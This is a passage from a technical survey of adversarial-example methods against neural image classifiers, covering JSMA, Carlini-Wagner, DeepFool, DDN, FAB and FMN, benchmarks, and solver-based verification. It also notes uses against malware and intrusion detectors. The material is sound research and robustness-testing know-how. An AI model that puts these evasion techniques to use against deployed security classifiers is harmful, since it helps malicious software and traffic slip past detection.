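                   S_i = a_i · |b_i|   otherwise

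to decrease x_i:   S_i = 0             if a_i > 0 or b_i < 0
                   S_i = |a_i| · b_i   otherwise
```

A feature is worth increasing if doing so raises the target class's output and lowers the total of the other classes' outputs. The second formula applies the same test to decreasing a feature. Because the score is the product of the two effects, a feature that has only one of them scores zero, however large that effect is.

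Papernot and colleagues found that very few single pixels met both conditions, so they scored pairs. In their example, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Increasing the first raises the target strongly but also raises the others slightly, so it scores zero. Increasing the second lowers the others a great deal but also lowers the target slightly, so it scores zero too. Together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, which meets both conditions and gives a score of 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55.

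The trouble with pairs is their number. An input with n features has n(n − 1)/2 of them, so doubling the features roughly quadruples the pairs:

| Input | Features | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit, 28 × 28 | 784 | 306,936 |
| Small colour photograph, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 4,717,056 |
| Colour photograph, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | about 11.3 billion |

The search has to compute a new set of scores each time it changes a pair. For the largest image in the table, storing one set as 32-bit numbers would take about 45 gigabytes. Papernot and colleagues note that pixels in larger groups could compensate for more of each other's flaws. However, even an image of a handwritten digit has 80 million groups of three pixels.

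### The loop and its settings

This is the version that increases features:

```
 1  x′ = x
 2  Γ = all features that can still increase
 3  repeat n·Υ/2 times, rounded down:
 4      compute a_i and b_i at x′ for every feature in Γ
 5      for each pair (p, q) in Γ:
 6          α = a_p + a_q,   β = b_p + b_q
 7      choose the pair with α > 0, β < 0 and the largest −α·β
 8      if there is none, return "nothing found"
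 9      add θ to both features, and cut them back to the range 0 to 1
10      remove from Γ each feature that has reached its limit
11      if f(x′) = t, return x′
12  return "nothing found"
```

The user sets θ, the change to each chosen feature, and Υ, the largest share of the features that the search may change. To decrease feature values, the user makes θ negative and reverses the two conditions in line 7. The search stops when the network returns the target class, when it reaches its limit on rounds, or when no pair qualifies.

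Papernot and colleagues chose θ = 1, which sets a pixel to full white in one step, because smaller steps changed more pixels. Smaller steps can still be better if L2 distance matters. In *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, Wiyatno and Xu (2018) ran their variant of JSMA on handwritten digits with θ = 1, then with θ = 0.1 and each pixel's total change limited to 0.5. The average number of changed pixels rose from 14.9 to 31.5, while the average L2 distance fell from 3.04 to 1.71.

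The method makes several assumptions. The network must be feedforward, meaning that it has no loops, and its activation functions must have derivatives. The second condition excludes little, because training by gradient descent requires the same. (ReLU has no slope at exactly zero, but software simply assigns one.)

The assumptions about the search are more restrictive. With θ = 1, JSMA uses the slope at a pixel's current value to estimate the effect of changing that pixel all the way to white. It also assumes that changing a few features is enough to change the class. For the largest image in the table above, changing 1% of the features would take 752 rounds, each starting with billions of feature pairs to search.

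The search is also greedy. It takes the best pair at each step and never revisits earlier choices, so a pixel turned white in the first round stays white even if later changes make that unnecessary. Restoring the changed features one at a time afterwards, and keeping each restoration that leaves the input misclassified, can remove such changes and takes little extra computation.

### The original experiment

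Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on a version of LeNet, an early image-recognition network, trained on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. They took three sets of 10,000 images and tried to turn each image into each of the nine other digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts. With θ = 1 and Υ = 14.5%, the search could change at most 112 of the 784 pixels. It succeeded in 97.10% of attempts, and the successful ones changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32. Each attempt took less than a second.

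The search failed more often when it started from a 0, 2 or 8, or when the target was a 1 or a 7.

In another 9,000 attempts, the search darkened pixels instead, and only 64.7% succeeded. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing pixels removes information the network needs to recognise the target. A simpler explanation is that most pixels in these images are already black, so there are far fewer to darken.

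Papernot and colleagues also recruited 349 people online to look at original and altered images. The participants named 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly. They were right about 90% of the time when the search had changed no more than 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% of the time when it had changed more. These results support the claim that the true class usually stayed the same, although the drop from 95.3% to about 90% suggests that it had become doubtful in some cases. They do not show that people cannot perceive the changes, as Papernot and colleagues conclude, because the participants only had to say whether they saw a digit and which one. Someone can recognise a 4 while noticing the white specks scattered over it. Starting from a completely black image, JSMA produced recognisable versions of 0, 2, 3 and 5, so it can add real features of the target digit.

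The success rate depends a good deal on the network. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, ran JSMA with the same settings on a LeNet with 99.49% test accuracy, and it succeeded in 87.34% of attempts. On a second LeNet, with 98.94% test accuracy, it succeeded in 96.7%.

### Logits or softmax outputs

The formulas work with either the logits or the softmax probabilities. Papernot and colleagues used the logits because softmax produced extreme derivatives that made the saliency maps less accurate.

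Softmax probabilities always add up to 1, so any change that raises the target's probability lowers the total of the others by the same amount. This makes b_i equal to −a_i for every feature, so the two conditions become one and the score is the square of a_i. Ranking features by this score is the same as ranking them by the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the target class. The best pair is the two best single features, so there is no need to compute the Jacobian or search through pairs.

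Papernot and colleagues described their approach as much more powerful than the earlier gradient methods. The extra information in the Jacobian affects the result only when the search uses logits, and there it seems to do harm. Wiyatno and Xu compared the two versions on three datasets, increasing pixels with θ = 1 and counting only the easiest target for each image. Both versions always succeeded, but they changed very different numbers of features on average:

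| | Logits | Softmax outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 52.0 | 17.9 |
| Pictures of clothing | 45.1 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 42.2 | 15.5 |

Combey and colleagues offer an explanation. The sum b_i counts every class other than the target equally, including classes that have no chance of winning. They consider an input to which the network gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 and 0, with the second class as the target. Only the first class stands in the way. Suppose that increasing either of two features changes the logits as follows:

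| | Class 1 | Class 2 (target) | Class 3 | Class 4 | Score from logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature p | +1 | +1 | 0 | −3 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Feature q | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

Feature p gets the higher score because it lowers class 4, which was already too low to be the predicted class. It doesn't narrow the gap between classes 1 and 2, while feature q narrows it by 2.

Softmax outputs avoid this problem, but when a network is extremely confident, the derivatives of its probabilities round to zero, as those of the cross-entropy loss do. Defensive distillation is a training method that produces such confidence, so it makes the softmax version of the attack fail almost completely, while the logit version still works.

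### Weighted, Taylor and Maximal JSMA

Combey and colleagues' Weighted JSMA keeps the logits but multiplies each competing class's derivative by that class's current probability:

```
b_i = Σ_(j≠t) p_j · ∂z_j/∂x_i
```

In the example above, feature p now has b = 0.5, which is positive, so it scores zero. Feature q has b = −0.5 and a score of 0.5. These scores do not vanish when the model is extremely confident, because the leading class then has a weight close to 1.

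Taylor JSMA also multiplies the derivatives by 1 − x_i, which is how much the feature can still increase, because a large derivative is of little use at a pixel that is already almost white.

Both variants clearly improve on the original. With at most 56 rounds and θ = 1, the results on test images were:

| | JSMA | Weighted | Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: success rate | 87.34% | 96.98% | 98.68% |
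| Digits: features changed | 44.63 | 38.10 | 35.50 |
| CIFAR-10: success rate | 84.91% | 94.99% | 96.96% |
| CIFAR-10: features changed | 46.13 | 38.82 | 37.45 |

The number of features changed is an average over each method's own successes. The variants also succeeded on images that defeated JSMA, which were presumably harder, so the averages probably understate the improvement. The variants are faster as well, because they need fewer rounds: on 1,000 digits with nine targets each, JSMA took 3,964 seconds and Taylor JSMA 2,797. (Carlini and Wagner's L0 method changes fewer features still, but takes more than fifty times as long on CIFAR-10.)

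Wiyatno and Xu focused more on the choices that JSMA leaves to the user. Their non-targeted version needs no target class because it looks for pixel changes that make the correct class less likely. Maximal JSMA also chooses whether to increase or decrease the pixel values. In each round, it scores every pair of pixels for every class in both directions and makes the change with the highest score, which requires the full Jacobian.

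Maximal JSMA helps most when the search uses logits, where it cut the average number of changed pixels on digits from 52.0 to 15.3. With softmax outputs, the average was 14.1, compared with 17.9 for the targeted version. On clothing and CIFAR-10, it changed slightly more features than the targeted softmax version, so Wiyatno and Xu's conclusion that it performs favourably on all the datasets is too generous if the aim is to change as few features as possible. But the targeted figures are the best of nine searches per image, while Maximal JSMA needs only one search.

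Sheatsley and colleagues split well-known attacks into components and recombined them into 576 searches, 192 of them for L0 distance. On handwritten digits, an untargeted form of JSMA ranked about 30th of those 192. It needed a normalised L0 budget of 0.17 to push accuracy below 1%, while the best search needed 0.10. Using the gradient directly instead of the saliency map almost always gave a better result, as did using a map taken from DeepFool, a method that steps towards the nearest boundary between classes. Their version of the JSMA map differs slightly from the original, but the result fits with the comparison of logits and softmax outputs, in which the version equivalent to a plain loss gradient also did better.

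### JSMA on the two-input network

At (0.5, 0.5), with B as the target, the logits give a = 0 and b = 1 for both features. Increasing either feature scores zero because b is positive. Decreasing one ought to help, since it lowers logit A and leaves logit B unchanged, but it scores 0 × 1 = 0. Decreasing both scores 0 × 2 = 0. JSMA therefore stops before changing anything. The Weighted, Taylor and Maximal versions also stop if they use logits, because each multiplies by the same zero.

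With softmax outputs, the derivative of B's probability is about −0.229 for each feature. Increasing the pair still scores zero, but decreasing it scores 0.458², or about 0.21. With θ = −1, and Υ = 100% so that the search may change both features, JSMA sets both to 0. The network classifies (0, 0) as B, so the search succeeds, at an L2 distance of about 0.71. Steps of −0.1 would end at (0.1, 0.1), which reduces the L2 distance to about 0.57 but still changes both features.

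Changing one feature would have been enough, because raising x1 alone to 1 also leads to class B. JSMA misses this because logit B does not change with x1 until x1 passes 0.6, which also stopped PGD when it started from the original input.

A random start let PGD succeed, but it works poorly under L0 distance. Changing every feature at random uses up the whole budget before the search begins, and Sheatsley and colleagues found that L0 searches with random starts were among the worst on digits. A start that changes only x1, say to 0.65, would still allow a one-feature solution. From there, the softmax version that scores single features raises x1 to 1 and succeeds. The logit version still gives x1 a score of zero because increasing x1 also raises logit A, even though logit B rises eight times as fast.

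### Malware, network traffic and sensor readings

JSMA suits data in which a feature is either present or absent. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) adapted it to Android apps, representing each app as a list of ones and zeros that record which properties it has. The search could only turn zeros into ones, since removing something might break the app, and it could only add entries to the manifest, a file that comes with every app. The classifier had two softmax outputs, so the saliency map simply picked the absent feature with the largest positive derivative for "benign". Even with these restrictions, the attack made the classifier label up to 85% of the malicious apps as benign.

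Most tables of data have more complicated rules. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, describes several adaptations of JSMA that try to respect them. One filters out changes that would violate a network protocol. Another converts mixed data into continuous numbers, runs JSMA on those, and moves the result to the nearest valid record. A third combines JSMA with PGD and uses a constraint solver to repair records that break rules learned from the data.

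A valid record with one changed feature may still not be an adversarial example. Dyrmishi and colleagues mention a loan applicant whose status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". The L0 distance is 1, but the applicant is now a greater risk, so rejecting the application is not an error.

Researchers still use JSMA to test intrusion detectors, often alongside newer methods. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) includes it among eight attacks on fifteen models for detecting malicious network traffic, and lists seven earlier studies in this field that used it. Alatawi generated the adversarial examples on one neural network and tried them on other models, so the success rates depend on both the quality of the search and how well the examples transfer.

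Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, used JSMA to produce training data from the records of a water-treatment test plant. Each record held 51 sensor and actuator values. They generated 112,480 adversarial examples from a dataset recorded while the plant was under attack, added them to records of normal operation, and trained detectors on the mixture. The detectors reached 95% accuracy on the attack dataset.

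That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 88% of the records in the attack dataset are normal, and a detector that never raised an alarm would also score about 88%. The adversarial examples also came from the dataset later used for testing. JSMA changes only a few values in a record, so the detectors may have trained on near-copies of the attacks they were tested on.

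## Minimising the distance to the original input

PGD accepts any misclassified input within its budget, and JSMA stops at the first one it reaches. Neither reduces the size of a change that already succeeds. A minimum-distance search does, but its constraint is hard to optimise because misclassification is a yes-or-no condition, which gives no gradient to follow. Minimum-distance methods differ mainly in what they use in place of that condition.

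### A penalty in place of the constraint

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty. For a target class t, they solved

```
minimise    c·‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t)
subject to  x + δ in [0, 1]ⁿ
```

The first term favours a small change, the second favours the target class, and the weight c sets the balance between them. They used L-BFGS, an optimisation method that chooses its steps by estimating the function's curvature from recent gradients, in a version that keeps every feature within its valid range.

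Nobody knows the right c in advance. If it is too large, the optimiser stays close to the original input and the class doesn't change. If it is too small, the optimiser reaches the target class but moves farther than it needs to. The searcher therefore solves the problem again and again and keeps the largest c that still produces the target class. (The paper asks for the smallest, which must be a slip, since c multiplies the distance here.)

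This procedure would give the exact answer if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but a neural network's loss is not, so the answer is approximate. The method still found a close adversarial example for every image Szegedy and colleagues tried. On one digit classifier with two hidden layers, the average perturbation was 0.058 per pixel (root mean square), or an L2 distance of about 1.6. A linear classifier whose training strongly penalised large weights needed 0.14 per pixel, but it also misclassified 20% of the unaltered test images.

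Goodfellow and colleagues agree that the method is reliable, but note that it took too much computation to generate adversarial examples during training.

### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, avoided the weight c by using geometry. If a classifier with two classes is linear, its boundary is flat, and the shortest way there has a formula. With m for the margin at the current point and w for the gradient of the margin, it is

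```
δ = −( m / ‖w‖² ) · w        with length m / ‖w‖
```

DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point, moves to where the boundary would then be, and repeats this until the class changes. The result often lies exactly on the boundary, so the method finally lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to cross it.

With more than two classes there is a boundary for each wrong class k, at an estimated distance of

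```
( z_y − z_k ) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖
```

The method moves to the nearest decision boundary, which may not be the boundary with the class that has the second-highest logit. If a class's logit trails by 2 and the gap closes at a rate of 4 per unit of distance, its boundary is 0.5 away, which is closer than the boundary of a class that trails by 1 with the gap closing at a rate of 1.

For L-infinity distance, every feature moves by the same amount, which is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute values in w. This is the fast gradient sign method with a calculated step length.

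DeepFool usually needs fewer than three rounds, but each round requires a gradient for every class it compares. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a collection of attack programs, lists the number of these classes as a setting and notes that DeepFool cannot target a chosen class.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. Each step takes the shortest way to the boundary from the current point, not from the original input, so several steps together can end farther from the original than necessary. The search also stops at the first misclassified point, without checking for a closer one.

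### The Carlini-Wagner L2 method

Carlini and Wagner went back to a penalty and redesigned the rest. They minimise

```
‖x′ − x‖² + c·q(x′)

where   q(x′) = max( max_(i≠t) z_i − z_t ,  −κ )
and     x′    = ½·( tanh(w) + 1 )
```

The weight c now multiplies the misclassification term, so a larger c puts more emphasis on reaching the target class. The function q measures how far the target's logit is below the largest of the other logits, and it is positive until the target's logit reaches that value.

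The confidence parameter κ sets a floor for q. With κ = 0, q stops falling once the two logits are equal, and the distance term pulls the search back to the boundary. With κ = 5, q keeps falling until the target's logit leads by 5. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 for the closest examples and larger values for examples meant to work on a second network too. For an untargeted search, q is the margin with the same floor.

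The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, lies between −1 and 1, so x′ stays between 0 and 1 for any w. A completely black or white pixel would need an infinite w, so the code uses a factor slightly larger than ½. Because the search changes w instead of x′, it can use an optimiser that doesn't enforce bounds. Carlini and Wagner chose Adam, which adapts the step size of each variable to its recent gradients. Plain gradient descent and descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took longer.

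An outer loop searches for c:

```
1  choose a small c, such as 0.01
2  repeat, for example, 9 times:
3      start from the w that gives x′ = x
4      run Adam on ‖x′ − x‖² + c·q(x′) for up to 10,000 steps
5      keep the closest x′ found so far that has class t
6      if this run succeeded, try a smaller c; otherwise try a larger one
7  return the closest x′ found
```

The numbers are the settings that Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) took from Carlini and Wagner for a later comparison in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*.

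The loop searches for the smallest c that succeeds. On handwritten digits, attacks with c below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while those with c above 1 always succeeded but found more distant examples. Carlini and Wagner compared the smallest successful c with the best one in hindsight. The smallest c gave a distance within 5% of the best in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%.

The solutions lie so close to the decision boundary that rounding their pixels to the 256 levels of a real image can stop them from being adversarial. Where necessary, Carlini and Wagner repaired the rounded image by changing one pixel value at a time, which always worked.

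### Seven objectives and three ways to stay in range

Carlini and Wagner arrived at this design by testing seven versions of q, each combined with three ways of keeping pixels in range: the tanh substitution, clipping the pixels after every step (projected descent), and clipping them inside the function that the optimiser minimises (clipped descent). Projected descent can work poorly with optimisers that use momentum, because clipping changes the point from which the next step starts. With clipped descent, a pixel pushed well past white has a derivative of zero and can get stuck there.

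They ran all 21 combinations on 1,000 random cases, with 20 values of c and 10,000 Adam steps for each. These are the average L2 distances on digits for a randomly chosen target class, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%:

| Objective | tanh | Clipped descent | Projected descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cross-entropy | 4.35 | 5.21 | 4.11 |
| 2. Gap between probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
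| 3. The same, smoothed | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| 4. Target's shortfall from a probability of 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| 5. Logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 4.20 | 3.47 |
| 6. Gap between logits | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| 7. The same, smoothed | 3.53 | 4.14 | 3.43 |

The averages include only successes, which makes objectives 2 to 4 look better than they are. An objective that fails on the hard cases can have a low average distance, as the gap between probabilities does in the first column.

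Carlini and Wagner adopted the gap between logits, which gave the smallest distances among the objectives that always succeeded. For the good objectives, the way of keeping pixels in range mattered much less, and projected descent was slightly better than the tanh change of variables. The change of variables is therefore more a convenience than the reason the method works.

Cross-entropy gave the largest distances among the four objectives that always succeeded. Carlini and Wagner call it the worst of the seven, but objectives 2 to 4 were surely worse, since they succeeded only 17% to 24% of the time with tanh and the hardest target for each image.

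With cross-entropy, they explain, no single c suits the whole path. They moved in a straight line from original images to adversarial examples and found that the target's logit changed almost linearly. Its probability therefore followed an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the original image and steep near the boundary. The average gradient of the cross-entropy objective was 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, about half a million times as large. A c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on, when the search moves in whichever direction changes the class fastest, regardless of distance. The gap between logits has a similar slope along the whole path, so one c can work throughout.

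This can't be true of every form of cross-entropy. The gradient of the correct class's loss has weight 1 − p_y, which is tiny when the network is confident, but the gradient of the target class's loss has weight 1 − p_t, which is close to 1 at the start. Objective 5 appears to be this second loss plus a constant, although the printed formula takes the logarithm of a negative number and must contain a misprint. Objective 5 did almost as well as the gap between logits.

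### The L0 and L-infinity versions

L0 distance gives descent nothing to follow, because a tiny change to a pixel counts as much as a complete one. Carlini and Wagner therefore use the L2 method to find out which pixels the search can do without:

```
1  allow every pixel to change
2  run the L2 method on the allowed pixels
3  if it fails, return the last adversarial example found
4  for each allowed pixel, estimate its contribution to lowering q
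   (its change times the derivative of q)
5  restore the pixel with the smallest contribution, and no longer allow it to change
6  go back to line 2
```

JSMA starts with no pixels allowed to change and adds them, whereas this method starts with all of them and removes them. When Carlini and Wagner removed the pixel with the smallest change, without using the derivative in line 4, the L0 distance was 1.5 times as large. Each round starts from the previous solution to save time. The method ends with a set from which it could not remove another pixel, but a smaller set may exist.

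L-infinity distance does have a gradient, but only for the largest change. Suppose that one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499. The distance term pushes the first one down and leaves the second alone, so the misclassification term is free to increase it. After the next step the second pixel may have the largest change, and the roles are reversed. Descent can go back and forth like this without getting anywhere. Carlini and Wagner's remedy is to penalise every change above a threshold τ:

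```
minimise    c·q(x + δ) + Σ max( |δ_i| − τ, 0 )
```

The threshold starts at 1. Whenever all the changes are below it, the method multiplies it by 0.9 and continues from the last solution. The search ends when the optimiser can no longer bring every change below the threshold.

### The two-input network under L2

At (0.5, 0.5), the gradient of the margin is (1, 1), so the Carlini-Wagner search lowers both features equally. After lowering each by s, the quantity it minimises is 2s² + c·(0.6 − 2s), which is smallest at s = c/2. The margin reaches zero at s = 0.3, so the smallest c that succeeds is 0.6:

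| c | Where the search settles | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0 |
| 1.0 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0 |

The perturbation is (−0.3, −0.3), with a length of 0.424. A larger c doesn't change it, because q stops falling at the boundary. DeepFool reaches the same point in one step, since −(0.6/2)·(1, 1) is also (−0.3, −0.3). Its extra 2% then moves the input into class B.

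Both answers are more than twice as far away as necessary. Beyond the bend at x1 = 0.6, the margin is 4.4 − 7·x1 + x2, which has gradient (−7, 1) and equals 1.4 when extended back to (0.5, 0.5). The shortest step from that point to the boundary is therefore (1.4/50)·(7, −1) = (0.196, −0.028), with a length of 0.198.

This error comes from the descent, not the penalty. With c = 0.6, the minimised quantity is 0.18 at the point found and 0.039 at the true nearest point. Carlini and Wagner state that for some c the penalised problem has the same solution as the original one, and here it does. But their statement concerns the global minimum, while descent only finds a local minimum that it can reach from where it starts.

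They knew this and recommended several random starts, each no farther from the original than the closest adversarial example found so far. On this network, about 35% of such points lie beyond the bend, so five starts would include at least one of them about 89% of the time. For a start beyond the bend, a c of 0.056 is enough.

The L0 version also gives the wrong answer here. It starts from the L2 solution, which changes both features, and then tries to restore x1 to its original value. Lowering the other feature alone cannot bring the margin below 0.1, so the method returns two as the minimum number of features to change, although raising x1 alone would have been enough.

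The method can fail if it starts from a poor point. It also needs the logits, because softmax outputs can become so extreme that their gradients round to zero. Defensive distillation stopped the L-BFGS search in this way, but not the Carlini-Wagner methods. The method needs a smooth function such as q in place of the constraint, which is hard to provide if the network contains steps without derivatives. It also needs many gradients, with Rony and colleagues counting between 21,000 and 54,000 on average, depending on the dataset.

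### Doing without the search over c

Much of that computation goes into finding c. When Rony and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner method on images of digits, the best c for each image ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, so no fixed value could have worked for all of them.

Their alternative is called decoupled direction and norm, or DDN. It uses gradients to decide only the direction of the perturbation and adjusts the length separately:

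```
1  δ = 0,  ε = 1
2  repeat K times:
3      g = gradient of L(x + δ, y), scaled to length 1
4      if x + δ is misclassified, ε = 0.95·ε; otherwise ε = 1.05·ε
5      δ = δ + α·g
6      rescale δ to length ε, and cut x + δ back to the range 0 to 1
7  return the closest misclassified point visited
```

The step size α shrinks from 1 to 0.01 during the run. DDN climbs the cross-entropy loss, which served Carlini and Wagner badly, but line 3 removes the problem of its changing gradient by always scaling it to length 1. (A gradient that has rounded to exactly zero would still stop it.)

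The 5% in line 4 follows from the number of steps, because 100 steps can shrink ε from 1 to about 0.006, which is small enough to find an image that differs from the original by one brightness level in one pixel. Near the boundary, ε alternates between growing and shrinking. Each pair of steps multiplies it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the search approaches the boundary in steps of 0.25%.

Croce and Hein (2019) improved on DeepFool with FAB, the method introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. Like DeepFool, FAB estimates the nearest boundary from the gradients at the current point. It then projects both the current point and the original input onto that boundary, and moves to a weighted average of the two projections. The original input's projection gets a weight of at most 10%, because the estimate is reliable only near the current point.

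FAB also keeps searching after it finds an adversarial example. It records the example and resumes from a point a tenth of the way back towards the original. At the end, it refines the result with a short search along the line to the original. FAB takes the valid range into account when it projects, whereas DeepFool only clips the result afterwards.

The two-input network shows what the second projection is for. Suppose that a restart begins at (0.65, 0.65), beyond the bend:

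| | Point | Distance from (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection of the current point (DeepFool's step) | (0.720, 0.640) | 0.261 |
| Projection of the original input | (0.696, 0.472) | 0.198 |
| Weighted average, 90% to 10% | (0.718, 0.623) | 0.250 |

DeepFool would stop at the first of these points. FAB starts its next round from near the third, and further rounds bring it closer to the second, the true nearest point. The table leaves out a small overshoot. Without a restart, FAB ends at (0.2, 0.2) like the others.

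FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't affect it, because the margin and its gradient grow by the same factor. On a CIFAR-10 defence with very large logits, PGD on cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 90.2%, while FAB reduced it to 0.3%. FAB's weakness is that it needs a gradient for every class in every round. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Croce and Hein suggest moving towards the boundary of one likely class at a time, while accepting any wrong class reached on the way.

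DDN works only for L2 distance. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to L0, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and L-infinity. Its method, FMN, also alternates between adjusting ε and changing δ, but it lowers the margin instead of raising the cross-entropy. It shortens δ when δ exceeds ε but never stretches it, because forced stretching hinders the search under distances other than L2. For L0, it keeps the ε largest changes and undoes the rest.

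FMN also needs no initial ε. Until it has found an adversarial example, it uses DeepFool's formula to estimate the distance to the boundary. In the two-input network, the first estimate is 0.6/√2 = 0.424, and the search then moves down the diagonal to (0.2, 0.2).

It can, however, start from an input that the network already assigns to another class. From (1, 0.5), it first halves the interval between that point and the original ten times to find where the class changes. This gives a point just past (0.7, 0.5), at a distance of 0.2, which is within about 1% of the true minimum. Starting at (0, 0) would lead back to the wrong boundary, so the starting point matters here too.

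Pintor and colleagues found FMN slightly weaker than some rivals on a few robust networks, and suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hinder its first steps. Later work has mostly adjusted FMN's components. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) treats the loss, the optimiser and the step-size schedule as settings to tune for each model. *HO-FMN* (2024) also starts with an infinite ε, so that the first steps can explore without a distance limit.

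### The best methods in 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 version of AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues gave every method the same number of passes through the network. For L2 distance, DDN ranked first on ImageNet and tied for first with Auto-PGD on CIFAR-10. DeepFool was among the worst for L2. The best method for L0 distance on both datasets was σ-zero, a newer gradient-based method designed for that distance.

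For L-infinity distance, the best method on both datasets was the targeted form of Auto-PGD, which is a fixed-budget search. Cinà and colleagues turned it into a minimum-distance search by running it with different values of ε to find the smallest one that succeeds. This is a search over one number, as with c, but ε is easier to search for because, unlike c, it directly limits the distance. A success at ε = 0.1 proves that the nearest adversarial example is at most 0.1 away.

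Nearly all the top methods rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the length of the step, and all of them reduce the step size as they run. Few of them use Adam, which Carlini and Wagner preferred.

No single method found the smallest known perturbation for every image, which is a reason to combine several. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines minimum-distance searches. Each distance found is an upper bound on the true minimum, so the smallest is the best estimate. The paper also allows runs that target a particular class and counts any misclassification they produce, as Croce and Hein do with FAB.

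Running several methods and keeping the smallest distance helps only if they don't all end at the same boundary. Started from (0.5, 0.5) on the two-input network, DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner method, DDN, FAB and FMN all end at the same one, so the smallest distance among the five would still be 0.424.

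## Encoding the network for a constraint solver

From (0.5, 0.5), DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner method and their successors go down the slope they start on and never reach the closer boundary beyond x1 = 0.6. A constraint solver takes as input the whole network, written as equations and inequalities, together with the region to search and the condition that the class is wrong. It looks for numbers that satisfy all of these at once, rather than following a slope. Any solution includes an adversarial example, and if the solver proves that there is no solution, the region contains no adversarial example.

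For the two-input network, with a budget of ε = 0.2 in L-infinity distance, the constraints are:

```
region:    0.3 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.7,    0.3 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.7
layer 1:   t1 = x1 − 0.6,     t2 = x1 + x2
ReLU 1:    (t1 ≤ 0 and h1 = 0)   or   (t1 ≥ 0 and h1 = t1)
ReLU 2:    (t2 ≤ 0 and h2 = 0)   or   (t2 ≥ 0 and h2 = t2)
logits:    A = h2,            B = 8·h1 + 0.4
wrong:     B ≥ A
```

Everything here is linear except the "or". Without it, the problem would be a linear program, in which a linear function is minimised or maximised under linear constraints. Standard software solves linear programs with many thousands of variables. The points that satisfy linear constraints form a single convex region, so the solver can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. An "or" can break that region into pieces, and the methods below differ mainly in how they handle this.

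With more than two classes, the last line becomes one constraint for each non-target class, requiring the target's logit to be at least as large as that class's logit. An untargeted search can run one such query for every wrong class.

### A linear program for one piece of the network

Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, remove each "or" by choosing a side. They run the network on the original input, note which ReLUs are on and which are off, and require every ReLU to stay that way. What remains is a linear program for the piece of input space around the original in which the network is linear. Its objective is the L-infinity distance, and its target is the class with the second-highest score. (Anyone implementing this should know that the paper's formula for the fixed ReLUs has the "on" and "off" outputs swapped.)

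Any input that the program returns is misclassified, so its distance is an upper bound on the true minimum. On the small network, the piece around (0.5, 0.5) is the region where x1 ≤ 0.6, and the program returns (0.2, 0.2), at an L-infinity distance of 0.3. This is the exact minimum for that piece, but the nearest adversarial example overall is in the next piece, which the program does not search.

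Most of the inequalities don't affect the solution, so Bastani and colleagues first solve with only the equations, then add whichever inequalities the solution violates and solve again. This cut the time per digit from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

On a LeNet for handwritten digits, Bastani and colleagues found adversarial examples for 7.15% of test images while changing no pixel by more than 20 of the 255 brightness levels. The L-BFGS method of Szegedy and colleagues found them for 1.32%, but it is a weak baseline because it was designed for L2 distance. If the comparison used an L-infinity penalty instead, as Bastani and colleagues describe, the optimiser had the same difficulty reducing the largest pixel change that Carlini and Wagner later reported for gradient descent.

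In their retraining experiment, two rounds of training on adversarial examples from L-BFGS cut the share of images for which L-BFGS succeeded by a quarter, from 1.32% to 0.99%. The linear program's success rate barely changed, from 7.15% to 6.97%, so the training had mostly protected the network against one search method. Training on examples from the linear program lowered the linear program's success rate to 5.03%.

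### Reluplex

To cover the whole region, a solver has to account for every piece the region touches. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, which is four for the small network and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for one with 300 ReLUs. Listing them all is feasible only for tiny networks.

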